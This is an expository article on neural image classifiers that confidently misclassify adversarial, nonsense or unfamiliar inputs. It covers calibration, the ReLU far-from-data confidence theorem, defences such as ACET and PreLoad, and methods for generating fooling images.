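# Confidently classified input regions in neural classifiers as indicators of brittleness

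## What a confident region is and when it is wrong

A neural classifier is a network that assigns an input, most often an image, to one class from a fixed list. It also outputs a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people tend to read as the chance that the answer is right. Networks that do well on test photographs can also assign a class with confidence near 1 to images that show something else or nothing recognisable. Researchers have explored the sets of inputs that a network classifies with high confidence and found a great many such errors in them. These errors may indicate that the network is brittle, meaning that it tends to fail under input changes it should handle. They may instead be a by-product of having to give some answer at every point of a huge space, most of which never comes up in practice. Nearly all of the evidence concerns image classifiers and may not apply to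 other systems.

### From scores to regions

To a network, an image is a list of numbers: 784 of them for a 28 × 28 greyscale picture of a digit. That makes every possible image a point x in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. The network turns x into one raw score per class, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write in the standard form

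p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence.

If three classes have logits 6, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 403, 2.7 and 1, so softmax gives the leading class a confidence of 403/407, or 0.99. Subtracting 100 from every logit leaves that confidence unchanged, because the common factor exp(−100) cancels. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and its probabilities must add up to one. Unless the designers add a class for "none of these", the network can reject an input only by spreading probability thinly across the classes. *GIM* (2020), which proposes a classifier with a built-in way of detecting unfamiliar data, gives an example in which points from a class absent from training fall in the region of a trained class and receive high confidence for it.

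For a class k and a threshold τ, the confident region is the set

{x : p_k(x) ≥ τ},

that is, every input to which the network gives class k with confidence of at least τ. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, call this a class manifold, and Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, call it a superlevel set. The threshold is the researcher's choice. Fort and colleagues often use 50%, while work on nonsense images tends to ask for 99% or more. Once τ is above 0.5, the regions of two different classes cannot overlap.

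### A region that ignores its training data

With two classes the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), where t is the difference between the two logits. The simplest case is a linear classifier, in which t = w·x for some vector of weights w that training has to find. (This is logistic regression, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, also use as their simplest case. They add a constant b, which only slides the boundary along.)

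For τ = 0.99, the condition σ(w·x) ≥ 0.99 holds when exp(−w·x) ≤ 1/99, or equivalently w·x ≥ ln 99 ≈ 4.6. The confident region is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

Let w = (2, 1), and suppose every training example of the class lies close to the point (2, 1). At that point, w·x = 5 and the confidence is 0.993. At (20, 10), ten times as far from the origin, w·x = 50 and the confidence differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²². The point (−1000, 2005) is over two thousand units from any of these examples, but w·x is again 5, so it receives the same 0.993 confidence as a typical member of the class.

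The training data determine the direction and length of w, and therefore which way the boundary faces and where it lies. More data would move the boundary without changing its shape. The region cannot close up around the examples, because a set of the form w·x ≥ 4.6 is bounded on only one side.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so only a bounded part of the half-space contains valid images. Most images in that part still look like noise to a person. Deep networks also have curved boundaries, and the calculation above does not prove that their regions extend in the same way.

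### Four ways to be confidently wrong

A confident region is defined without regard to whether the predictions in it are correct. Calling a point in it an error requires a reference label to compare with the prediction. This label is usually a human judgement, and "none of these classes" must be an allowed answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues use the term "human oracle", but human judgement is fallible. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, estimate that their own graduate students scored about 90% on a set of hard photographs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, note that people can sometimes make out the class in an artificial image once they know what the network answered. The number of errors therefore depends, in borderline cases, on who is asked and what they already know, but the cases below are far from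 borderline.

A confident error is an input inside a confident region whose reference label differs from the predicted class. The best-known confident errors are very close to inputs that the network classifies correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the prediction. They found changes that people can hardly see, and called the altered images adversarial examples. In the standard example, Goodfellow and colleagues shifted each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The network's prediction changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the picture. At τ = 0.99, the altered photograph is in the confident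 region for "gibbon", while the original is in no confident region.

Other errors occur on inputs that resemble none of the network's classes. Nguyen and colleagues produced images that look like television static but that a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, classified as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. They call these fooling images. In one example, the network classified static as a motorcycle. The reference label for that image is "none of these", which does not depend on any nearby photograph of a motorcycle.

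An input can also be changed from one class to another without changing the network's prediction. Balasubramanian and colleagues start from a photograph of a goose and alter it step by step towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier, choosing steps that keep the network's confidence unchanged. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classifies every picture along the way as a goose with very high confidence, including the last one, in which people plainly see a dog. This is an invariance error, in which the network makes the same prediction for two inputs with different reference labels.

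Finally, classifiers can be confidently wrong about ordinary, unaltered photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues collected thousands that ResNet-50 misclassifies, including one of a fox squirrel that it labels a sea lion with 99% confidence.

These descriptions can overlap, because an error's kind depends partly on which input it is compared with. The last picture on the path from the goose is almost indistinguishable from the terrier photograph that the search aimed for. If the network classifies that photograph correctly, the picture is an invariance error relative to the goose and an adversarial example relative to the terrier. The static and the squirrel can each be identified as errors using only a reference label for that image.

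### Why calibration does not remove the problem

Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, its predictions with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. For example, 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. Predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, with more weight on fuller bins.

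In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that deep networks were overconfident, with average confidence well above accuracy. They also found a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T chosen on held-out data. But in *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three more recent networks on ImageNet and found them underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016.

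Calibration does not constrain a classifier's confidence on static, because it is defined as an average over a distribution of inputs that does not include static. For example, a classifier might be tested on 10,000 photographs. It gives 8,000 of them a confidence of 0.99 and gets 7,920 right, and it gives the other 2,000 a confidence of 0.70 and gets 1,400 right. Accuracy equals confidence in both groups, so the calibration error is zero. The same classifier might give 0.99 to every possible image of static, and its calibration error would still be zero as long as the test set contained no static. If 2,000 such images were added to the test set, the group at 0.99 would hold 10,000 predictions with 7,920 right. Its accuracy would drop to 79.2%, and the overall calibration error would rise from zero to 0.165, even though the classifier had not changed.

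Temperature scaling cannot help much here. Dividing the logits by T changes the condition for 99% confidence from w·x ≥ 4.6 to w·x ≥ 4.6T, which still defines a half-space. With T = 2, the boundary moves to w·x = 9.2, and the point (−1000, 2050), where w·x = 50, is still well inside the region.

Experiments on changed data give similar results. Hekler and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs with increasing severity. At the highest severity, temperature scaling raised the calibration error of EVA, one of the recent networks, by 0.034 compared with the unscaled network. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared calibration methods on eight tasks, from animal photographs to mammograms, under realistic changes such as a new scanner or a different population. Better calibration on the changed data often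 meant worse calibration on the original data. A classifier is calibrated to some distribution, and it seems hard to calibrate it to all the relevant ones at once. Temperature scaling is still useful in the search for errors. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applies it to every classifier under study, to try to rule out the possibility that the confident errors it finds come from poor calibration of the kind Guo and colleagues reported.

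Confidence is still useful for comparing inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) describes the softmax probability as misleading in isolation but uses it to rank inputs, on the premise that wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower than right answers. Hendrycks and colleagues later still rated that ranking as competitive. It did little better than chance on their own collection of unfamiliar objects, but they had picked those images because a network classified them with high confidence.

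### Errors, brittleness and exploitability

After finding their nonsense images, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that such false positives "could be exploited wherever DNNs [deep neural networks] are deployed". They imagined a security camera that accepts white noise in place of a face and a web page whose background misleads an image-driven search engine, but they tested neither. Getting from the nonsense images to these attacks involves three separate claims, and it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing.

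One misclassified image in a confident region is enough to show that the region contains errors. The linear classifier above has such an image because of its geometry alone, however well it does on real data.

Brittleness describes how a classifier responds to change, so a claim that a classifier is brittle has to specify which changes it should withstand and, usually, how often it fails to. The panda is a fairly clear case, since a change that people cannot see should not make the classifier label it a gibbon. Static is a less clear case. The problem there is that the network's confidence stayed high when nothing in the input justified it, since nobody expects a network to recognize a motorcycle after noise has replaced the image. A certificate is a proof that the output keeps a stated property for every input in a stated set. It can rule out the panda's kind of error within that set without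 ruling out confident classifications of static.

The squirrel shows that such errors exist, but not how often they occur. On the collection it comes from, DenseNet-121, which played no part in choosing the photographs, was right about 2% of the time, while ordinary classifiers are right at least 90% of the time on the usual images of the same classes. The collection was heavily filtered for difficult photographs. For dragonflies, Hendrycks and colleagues began with 81,413 photographs. Removing those that their ResNet-50 networks could handle left 8,925, a further filter for variety left 1,452, and they picked 80 of these by hand. The 2% figure is good evidence that different networks share weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often a network fails on dragonflies in general.

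An error is exploitable if someone can trigger it with inputs they control and gain from it in a real system. This depends on the system at least as much as on the network. For example, a classifier that inspects parts under a fixed camera in a locked factory may accept static, but nobody can exploit this unless they can put static in front of the camera. An attacker who can submit any input, on the other hand, may not need subtle methods. MIT Technology Review's *A new set of images that fool AI* (2019) reports an argument by researchers at Google Brain and Princeton that a hacker would probably submit a completely different photograph rather than add a noise pattern to an existing one.

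Errors inside confident regions are now easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether they are evidence that a classifier is brittle or that anyone could exploit it. The answer depends largely on why the regions extend so far beyond the training data.

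## Why confidence extends far beyond the training data

Standard training is discriminative, meaning that it fits a network to tell the given classes apart without modelling what images of those classes look like. It adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y(x) for an example x with correct class y, averaged over the training set. This loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training examples, so two networks with the same outputs there have the same loss, even if one classifies an image of random noise with 10% confidence and the other with 99.9%.

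### What the loss leaves open

It is easy to construct such pairs of networks. Most modern image classifiers contain units that apply the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) combines three of them:

ReLU(x − c + ε) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − ε) = max(ε − |x − c|, 0).

The result is a tent-shaped function centred on c and zero everywhere outside the tent. Adding a tent that fits between two test inputs doesn't change the network's output at either. The paper uses this to prove that, for any finite set of inputs between 0 and 1, there are two different ReLU networks that give identical outputs on all of them. More data would narrow the gaps between inputs but not close them.

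High confidence at one point also doesn't guarantee high confidence nearby. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives a two-class example in which the correct class has logit A − nd and the other has logit 0, where d is the distance moved from a training point in a chosen direction. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the confidence in the correct class at the training point is 99.995%, and the loss is close to zero. A step of 0.02 lowers the correct class's logit to −10 and its confidence to 0.005%.

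These constructions show what is possible at low loss, which may differ from what training usually produces. Training does tend to produce very large gaps between logits at the data, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises relative to the others, and never quite reaches zero. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top probability above 0.99999 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A probability that high requires the leading logit to exceed every other by at least 11.5. The loss has no term that reduces this gap away from the data, so its size there depends on the kind of function the network computes.

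### Nearly linear networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the function a neural classifier computes is close to linear, and that in many dimensions linearity is enough to let small changes to each input add up to a large change in the output. Take a linear score w·x over n pixels, where the weights have average absolute value m. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by εmn. For a 784-pixel digit with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the increase is 7.84, enough to raise a two-class confidence from 50% to 99.96%. With only 100 pixels, the same step would increase the score by 1 and raise the confidence to 73%.

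Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers favour nearly linear parts, such as ReLU and maxout units, because these are easier to train. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's logits along a line through an image of a handwritten 4. The logits followed straight segments, and the wrong predictions became more extreme as the line moved away from the digit.

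Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to what they call rubbish class examples, which are inputs that a person would not assign to any class. If scores grow with distance from the data, random noise should often receive high confidence, without any search for inputs that do. To test this, they generated 10,000 noise inputs by drawing each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, gave any class a probability above 0.5. A maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the inputs, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. Softmax regression, which is purely linear, made errors on 59.8%, with an average confidence of 70.8%, so the effect does not require depth. Among the inputs it got wrong, the maxout network labelled 45.3% as 5s and none as 8s, as one might expect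 if a few logits grow faster than the rest.

However, MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, and about two-thirds of the values drawn from that distribution fall outside this range. Nearly all of the noise samples are therefore not valid images.

Later work disputes the linear explanation for adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) constructs two classes of 100 × 100 images that a linear classifier separates perfectly. Perturbing these images in the usual adversarial way produces genuine images of the other class, so linearity alone cannot predict which tasks will have adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divides the path from an image to its adversarial version into pieces on which the network is exactly linear. The two ends lie in different pieces, and adversarial directions cross more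 pieces than random ones do. This is strong evidence against treating a network as a single linear function around each image, but weaker evidence against a steady overall trend, since the number of pieces doesn't show how much the slope changes between them. Both objections concern small steps near the data. Far from the data, a finite number of linear pieces is enough to produce high confidence, which is a much weaker condition than linearity around each image.

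### The theorem for ReLU networks

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence gets arbitrarily close to 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The proof relies only on the fact that such a network computes a piecewise linear function.

Each ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. When the set of units that pass their input through is fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds. The logits are then an affine function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row for each class and a is a vector of offsets. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a convex region with flat sides, meaning that the straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it. A network with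 N units has at most 2^N patterns, so there are finitely many regions and the network is piecewise affine. Convolutions, skip connections and pooling all preserve this structure.

Multiplying any input x by a growing scale α traces a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the ray cannot leave a region and later return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

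In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. The gap between classes k and l is

α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l).

Let k be the class with the largest v_k·x. Except in a negligible set of directions where classes tie, the gap between k's logit and that of every other class grows in proportion to α. The confidence in k is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−gap)), where the sum is over the other classes, so it tends to 1 as the gaps grow.

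Suppose there are two classes, the offsets are zero and the gap at scale 1 is 0.5:

| Scale α | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

Offsets delay high confidence but don't prevent it. If they favoured the other class by 20, the gap would reach 10 at scale 60 instead of 20. More classes also delay it. With 1,000 classes and an equal gap over each of the 999 losing classes, confidence is about 95.7% at scale 20 and 99.97% at scale 30. The winning class depends on the slopes in the last region and may differ from the class the network predicts for x.

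Temperature scaling fails here, as it does in the half-space example. Dividing every gap by a constant makes confidence rise more slowly, but it still approaches 1. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because these inputs have high confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that post-processing the outputs cannot solve the problem.

### How far the theorem reaches

One premise is that no two rows of V are identical in any region. If two classes had the same row, the gap between their logits would stay constant along the ray. Hein and colleagues consider this "hardly imaginable" for a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. But it is possible to construct a non-constant network with identical rows. A one-dimensional classifier with tent-shaped logits outputs exactly zero outside the tents, so all its rows match in the outermost regions and every class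 gets the same confidence there. Each tent requires weights of 1, −2 and 1 to cancel exactly, and nothing in the loss favors that. High confidence far from the data therefore seems to result more from how people train ReLU networks than from what these networks can represent.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem holds only if inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so a ray may leave the range of valid images long before it enters its last region. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested its effect by scaling up uniform noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for their MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When they clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, each network still gave over 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the clipped inputs.

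Most of those clipped images look little like static. At scale 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values (those above about 0.12) to the maximum, which leaves an almost white image. The experiment shows that confident regions extend into the valid range, but the theorem doesn't explain how much of that range they fill.

The proof also depends on ReLU's straight segments. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that it does not automatically apply to smooth alternatives such as GELU. The GELU network they measured diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens towards zero on one side and grows along a straight line on the other.

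Layer normalisation has a larger effect. It rescales the values in a layer to a fixed mean and spread for each input, so the logits computed from them cannot grow without limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) notes that the theorem's conclusion therefore does not apply to such networks. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a related result for infinitely wide networks that predict a number instead of a class. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected outputs grow without limit, but a single normalised layer anywhere in the network keeps them bounded.

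Their proof relies on how gradient descent selects among the weights that fit the data. Ziomek and colleagues also show that, even in a network with layer normalisation, some weights with the lowest possible training loss give arbitrarily large outputs, so here too the loss alone does not determine how large the outputs can get.

Bounded logits can still give high confidence. A network that reaches 99.999% confidence on its training photographs must be able to produce a logit gap of at least 11.5, and the same gap on an image of static would give the same confidence.

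### Confidence that fades with distance

Some classifiers do become uncertain far from their data. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training points x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

Each term is a bump around one training point, and γ sets how quickly it fades. Hein and colleagues prove that every class receives a confidence within ε of 1/K, where K is the number of classes, once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

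r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

Here A is the largest total difference in weights between two classes, the maximum of Σ_l |α_jl − α_kl| over pairs j and k. The result follows because no logit gap can exceed A exp(−γr²) at distance r from the data. This bound shrinks towards zero as r grows, and softmax gives nearly equal probabilities when all the gaps are near zero. For example, with ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, every confidence lies between 9% and 11% at any point more than 2.64 units from the data.

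This fits the noise experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which an RBF network made no errors. On adversarial digits, their RBF network was wrong 55.4% of the time, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, RBF units respond only near particular points, so they do not recognise an object that has moved or changed in appearance. When the researchers tried deeper RBF networks, every one that resisted adversarial changes had a high error on its own training set.

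Other designs try to combine learned features with confidence that fades away from the training data. *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (2022) keeps the regions of a trained ReLU network but replaces the affine function in each one with a Gaussian bump fitted to nearby data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, measures how densely training data fill the space of a network's internal features. It uses the fact that every ray ends in one affine piece to show that the features of a distant input move to where this density is close to zero. The same geometry that leads to high confidence in a standard classifier therefore leads to low evidence when a design computes density from the features.

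### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to lower confidence by adding noise images to the training data. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

(1/N) Σ_i L_CE(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ E[max_k log p_k(Z)],

where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss over N training examples and Z is a random noise image. The added term is smallest when all classes have equal probability.

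Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) replaces each noise image with the nearby image on which the network is most confident. "Nearby" means that no pixel value changes by more than ε = 0.3. The added term becomes

λ E[max over ‖u − Z‖_∞ ≤ ε of max_k log p_k(u)],

and a 40-step gradient search approximates the inner maximum. Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels and half were uniform noise. The researchers blurred both kinds to give them some larger-scale structure, then stretched the contrast back to the full range. With λ = 1, noise made up half of every training batch.

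The mean confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks, in per cent, was:

| Test inputs | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs of other classes | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| Adversarial examples | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 |

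With ten classes, a network's confidence in its top class can't fall below 10%. CEDA reached this minimum on noise, but a search within 0.3 of the same noise still found images with nearly full confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same problem when a network they trained to make no errors on noise made errors again after one small step away from it. ACET largely removed the high confidence near noise, and its test error was 8.44%, against 8.87% for ordinary training. Neither method changed the confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. Training on noise apparently does little to lower a network's confidence on unfamiliar animals.

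The theorem still applies to networks trained with ACET, because they are still ReLU networks. ACET raised the median scale needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but the scale stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. After clipping, 3.4% of the scaled noise was still overconfident with ACET for CIFAR-10, compared with 50.2% for SVHN.

More recent experiments are less encouraging. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) retested both methods on a CIFAR-10 network. Mean confidence on SVHN was 84.2% after ordinary training, 71.6% after CEDA and 82.2% after ACET. Hein and colleagues had reported much lower values of 32.7% for CEDA and 26.3% for ACET. On uniform noise, both methods still lowered mean confidence to about 10%. On a separate set of noise images, however, it fell only from 85.6% with ordinary training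 to 60.5% with CEDA and 64.7% with ACET, whereas Hein and colleagues had reported 10% for both methods on their own noise. The benefit may therefore depend on details of the network and its training, for both noise and real images from other datasets. On ImageNet, the methods barely changed mean confidence on a collection of unfamiliar photographs, which was 43.8% with ordinary training, 44.4% with CEDA and 43.0% with ACET.

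Tang and colleagues propose replacing the noise with ambiguous images. They compress the training images into short codes, look for sharp boundaries between the areas around neighbouring codes, and turn blended codes from near those boundaries back into images. Training for low confidence on these images cut the figure to 13.2% on SVHN and 35.0% on ImageNet. They say this does not reduce accuracy, but in their results the test error rose from 5.8% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet.

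### An extra class that outgrows the others

Adding a class for "none of these" looks like an obvious remedy, but an ordinary extra class is just one more row of V. The theorem then says that some class wins along each ray, without saying that it will be the extra one. Rashid and colleagues developed a method called PreLoad, which they first released in 2023, to make sure that it is. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the network's final internal features G(x), whereas PreLoad gives the extra class the logit

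z_extra(x) = w·G(x)² + b,

where the square applies to each feature separately and every weight in w is positive.

In the last region of a ray, the features generally grow in proportion to the scale t, so the ordinary logits grow at most linearly in t and the extra logit quadratically. For example, if an ordinary logit is 5t and the extra logit is 0.1t², then at t = 10 the ordinary logit is 50 and the extra logit is 10. The two are equal at t = 50. At t = 60 the extra logit is 360 and the ordinary logit is 300, so the ordinary class has almost no probability.

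Rashid and colleagues prove two guarantees about the limit as t grows. For any network with this extra class, the confidence in an original class cannot tend to 1, but this alone is a weak guarantee because a limit of 0.999 would satisfy it. For ReLU networks, they prove that the extra class eventually scores highest along almost every ray, under a condition on the rows similar to the one in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Neither result gives the distance at which confidence must fall. If the crossing at t = 50 lies outside the valid pixel range, the guarantee does not limit confidence on any actual image.

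The PreLoad experiments tested the two situations separately, using noise multiplied by 10,000 as the distant inputs. Each detection threshold was set so that the classifier accepted 95% of genuine test images. At that threshold, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted all of the distant inputs and PreLoad accepted none. A network with a standard extra class accepted an average of 20% over five runs, with an error bar of 20 percentage points. One run that accepted every distant input and four that accepted none would give those figures.

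On six sets of inputs within the normal pixel range, the ordinary network accepted 51.1% of inputs on average, compared with 5.7% for the network with the standard extra class and 6.0% for PreLoad. PreLoad's squared features made no visible difference on these inputs. Most of the improvement probably came from the 300,000 unrelated images that Rashid and colleagues used to train both kinds of extra class.

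## Finding nonsense images that classifiers accept with confidence

A more direct way to find nonsense images than testing random noise is to choose a class k and search the valid images for one that maximises p_k(x), without requiring it to look like anything. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2014 with evolutionary algorithms and with gradient ascent. They tested LeNet, a small digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94% on MNIST, and AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet photographs with an error rate of 42.6%. Later researchers have trained a second network to produce the images.

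### Evolving an image for every class

An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of images and keeps the ones that score best. It needs the network's output probabilities but not its weights. Nguyen and colleagues used a version called MAP-Elites, which stores the best image found so far for each class and repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the stored images at random.
2. Change it at random.
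3. Run the changed image through the network to get its confidence for every class.
4. Wherever that confidence beats the stored image's, replace the stored image for that class.

Suppose the stored images for "baseball" and "volleyball" have confidences of 0.35 and 0.05. Changing the baseball image produces a new image with confidences of 0.30 for baseball and 0.12 for volleyball. The new image replaces the stored volleyball image, and the baseball image stays. An altered image can pass from one class to another in this way, and in one run three kinds of lizard ended up with similar images.

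The results depend heavily on how the algorithm stores an image. With direct encoding, it stores every pixel value separately. It starts from random noise and gives each value a 10% chance of changing, a rate that halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like static. The algorithm can instead store the image as a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Its units apply functions such as a sine, which produces repetition, or a Gaussian, which produces mirror symmetry. One change to a CPPN can alter the whole picture, and the resulting images are regular patterns. People had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable pictures on the website Picbreeder, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their search would find recognisable ones too.

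Evolutionary search with direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that LeNet classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. Search with compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs) reached the same confidence after a few generations. The CPPN images shared some features with the digits. Images classified as a 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

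AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations of direct encoding, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image classified with at least 99% confidence. With CPPNs, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it classifies correctly is 86.7%, so a confidence threshold that excluded most of the CPPN images would also exclude about half of its correct answers.

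Many of the patterns contain some feature of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. The feature often repeats across the image. When the researchers erased some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence fell slightly in many images. This suggests that AlexNet adds up local features to get its score, and that the score depends little on how those features fit together.

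The search was less successful for dogs and cats than for other classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that ImageNet contains many more photographs of these animals, which may leave the network less overfitted to them. The second is that ImageNet divides them into many similar classes. Softmax gives high confidence to "Japanese spaniel" only if its logit is well above that of "Blenheim spaniel", but most spaniel-like features probably raise both. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

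### Following the gradient

Someone who has the network's weights can calculate which changes to an image will raise its confidence. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added. At each step they computed the gradient of p_k with respect to every pixel, then moved the pixels a short way along it, and they stopped when confidence reached 99.99%. Differentiating the softmax gives

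∇p_k = p_k (∇z_k − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j).

Each step therefore raises the logit of class k relative to a weighted average of all the logits. The formula has no term for resemblance to the training photographs, and the resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. When the researchers also shrank the pixel values slightly at each step, some recognisable features appeared, and average confidence fell only to 98.6%. How meaningless a fooling image looks thus depends partly on the constraints on the search.

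Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, starts from a photograph that the network classifies correctly and destroys the picture while keeping the label. Each step lowers the loss for the original class, and if the result is closer to the photograph than a chosen distance, the method pushes it back out to that distance. On CIFAR-10, the networks still gave the original label with nearly 100% confidence when the change was about as large as the image content. A second network, which Borji uses as a rough stand-in for a human viewer, recognised 48.5% of these images, but only about 15% of images altered with random noise of the same size. The altered images look like coloured noise, but they seem to retain more of the original object than that suggests.

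Borji also tested whether detectors would flag the images. Two that rely on the network's outputs, including softmax confidence, flagged none, as expected, since the search raises confidence. A detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training data flagged all of them. However, when the search also included this detector, the resulting images evaded it and fooled the classifier at least as often.

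### Training a generator

Evolution and gradient ascent adjust one image at a time. A generator, which is a network that turns random numbers into images, can produce any number of them once trained. Suhail and Sethi (2025) train a generator against a fixed classifier in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*. "Network inversion" here means finding inputs that lead to a given output, and "counterfeits" are synthetic images that the classifier accepts with high confidence although they differ from its training data.

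The generator receives random numbers together with a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the requested class and 0 for every other. Partway through, it also receives a grid of zeros with one row or column of ones that marks the same class. It outputs an image, and the classifier turns the image into probabilities. Training then changes the generator's weights, but not the classifier's, to lower the loss

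L = α L_KL + β L_CE + γ L_cosine + δ L_ortho,

where α, β, γ and δ set the weight of each term. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the classifier's probabilities are from the one-hot vector. L_CE is the cross-entropy for the requested class. L_cosine penalises generated images whose internal features point in similar directions, and L_ortho pushes the features towards being at right angles to one another. Without some pressure of this kind, a generator could satisfy the classifier by producing the same image for a class every time.

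An earlier version of the method used soft vectors, in which several classes have non-zero values. The one-hot vector asks for full confidence in one class. However, the first two terms of the loss largely duplicate each other. For a one-hot vector q with its 1 at class k, the divergence in its usual direction is

Σ_i q_i log(q_i / p_i) = −log p_k,

which is also the cross-entropy. Unless the implementation differs from this definition, L_KL adds weight to the demand for confidence but no new demand.

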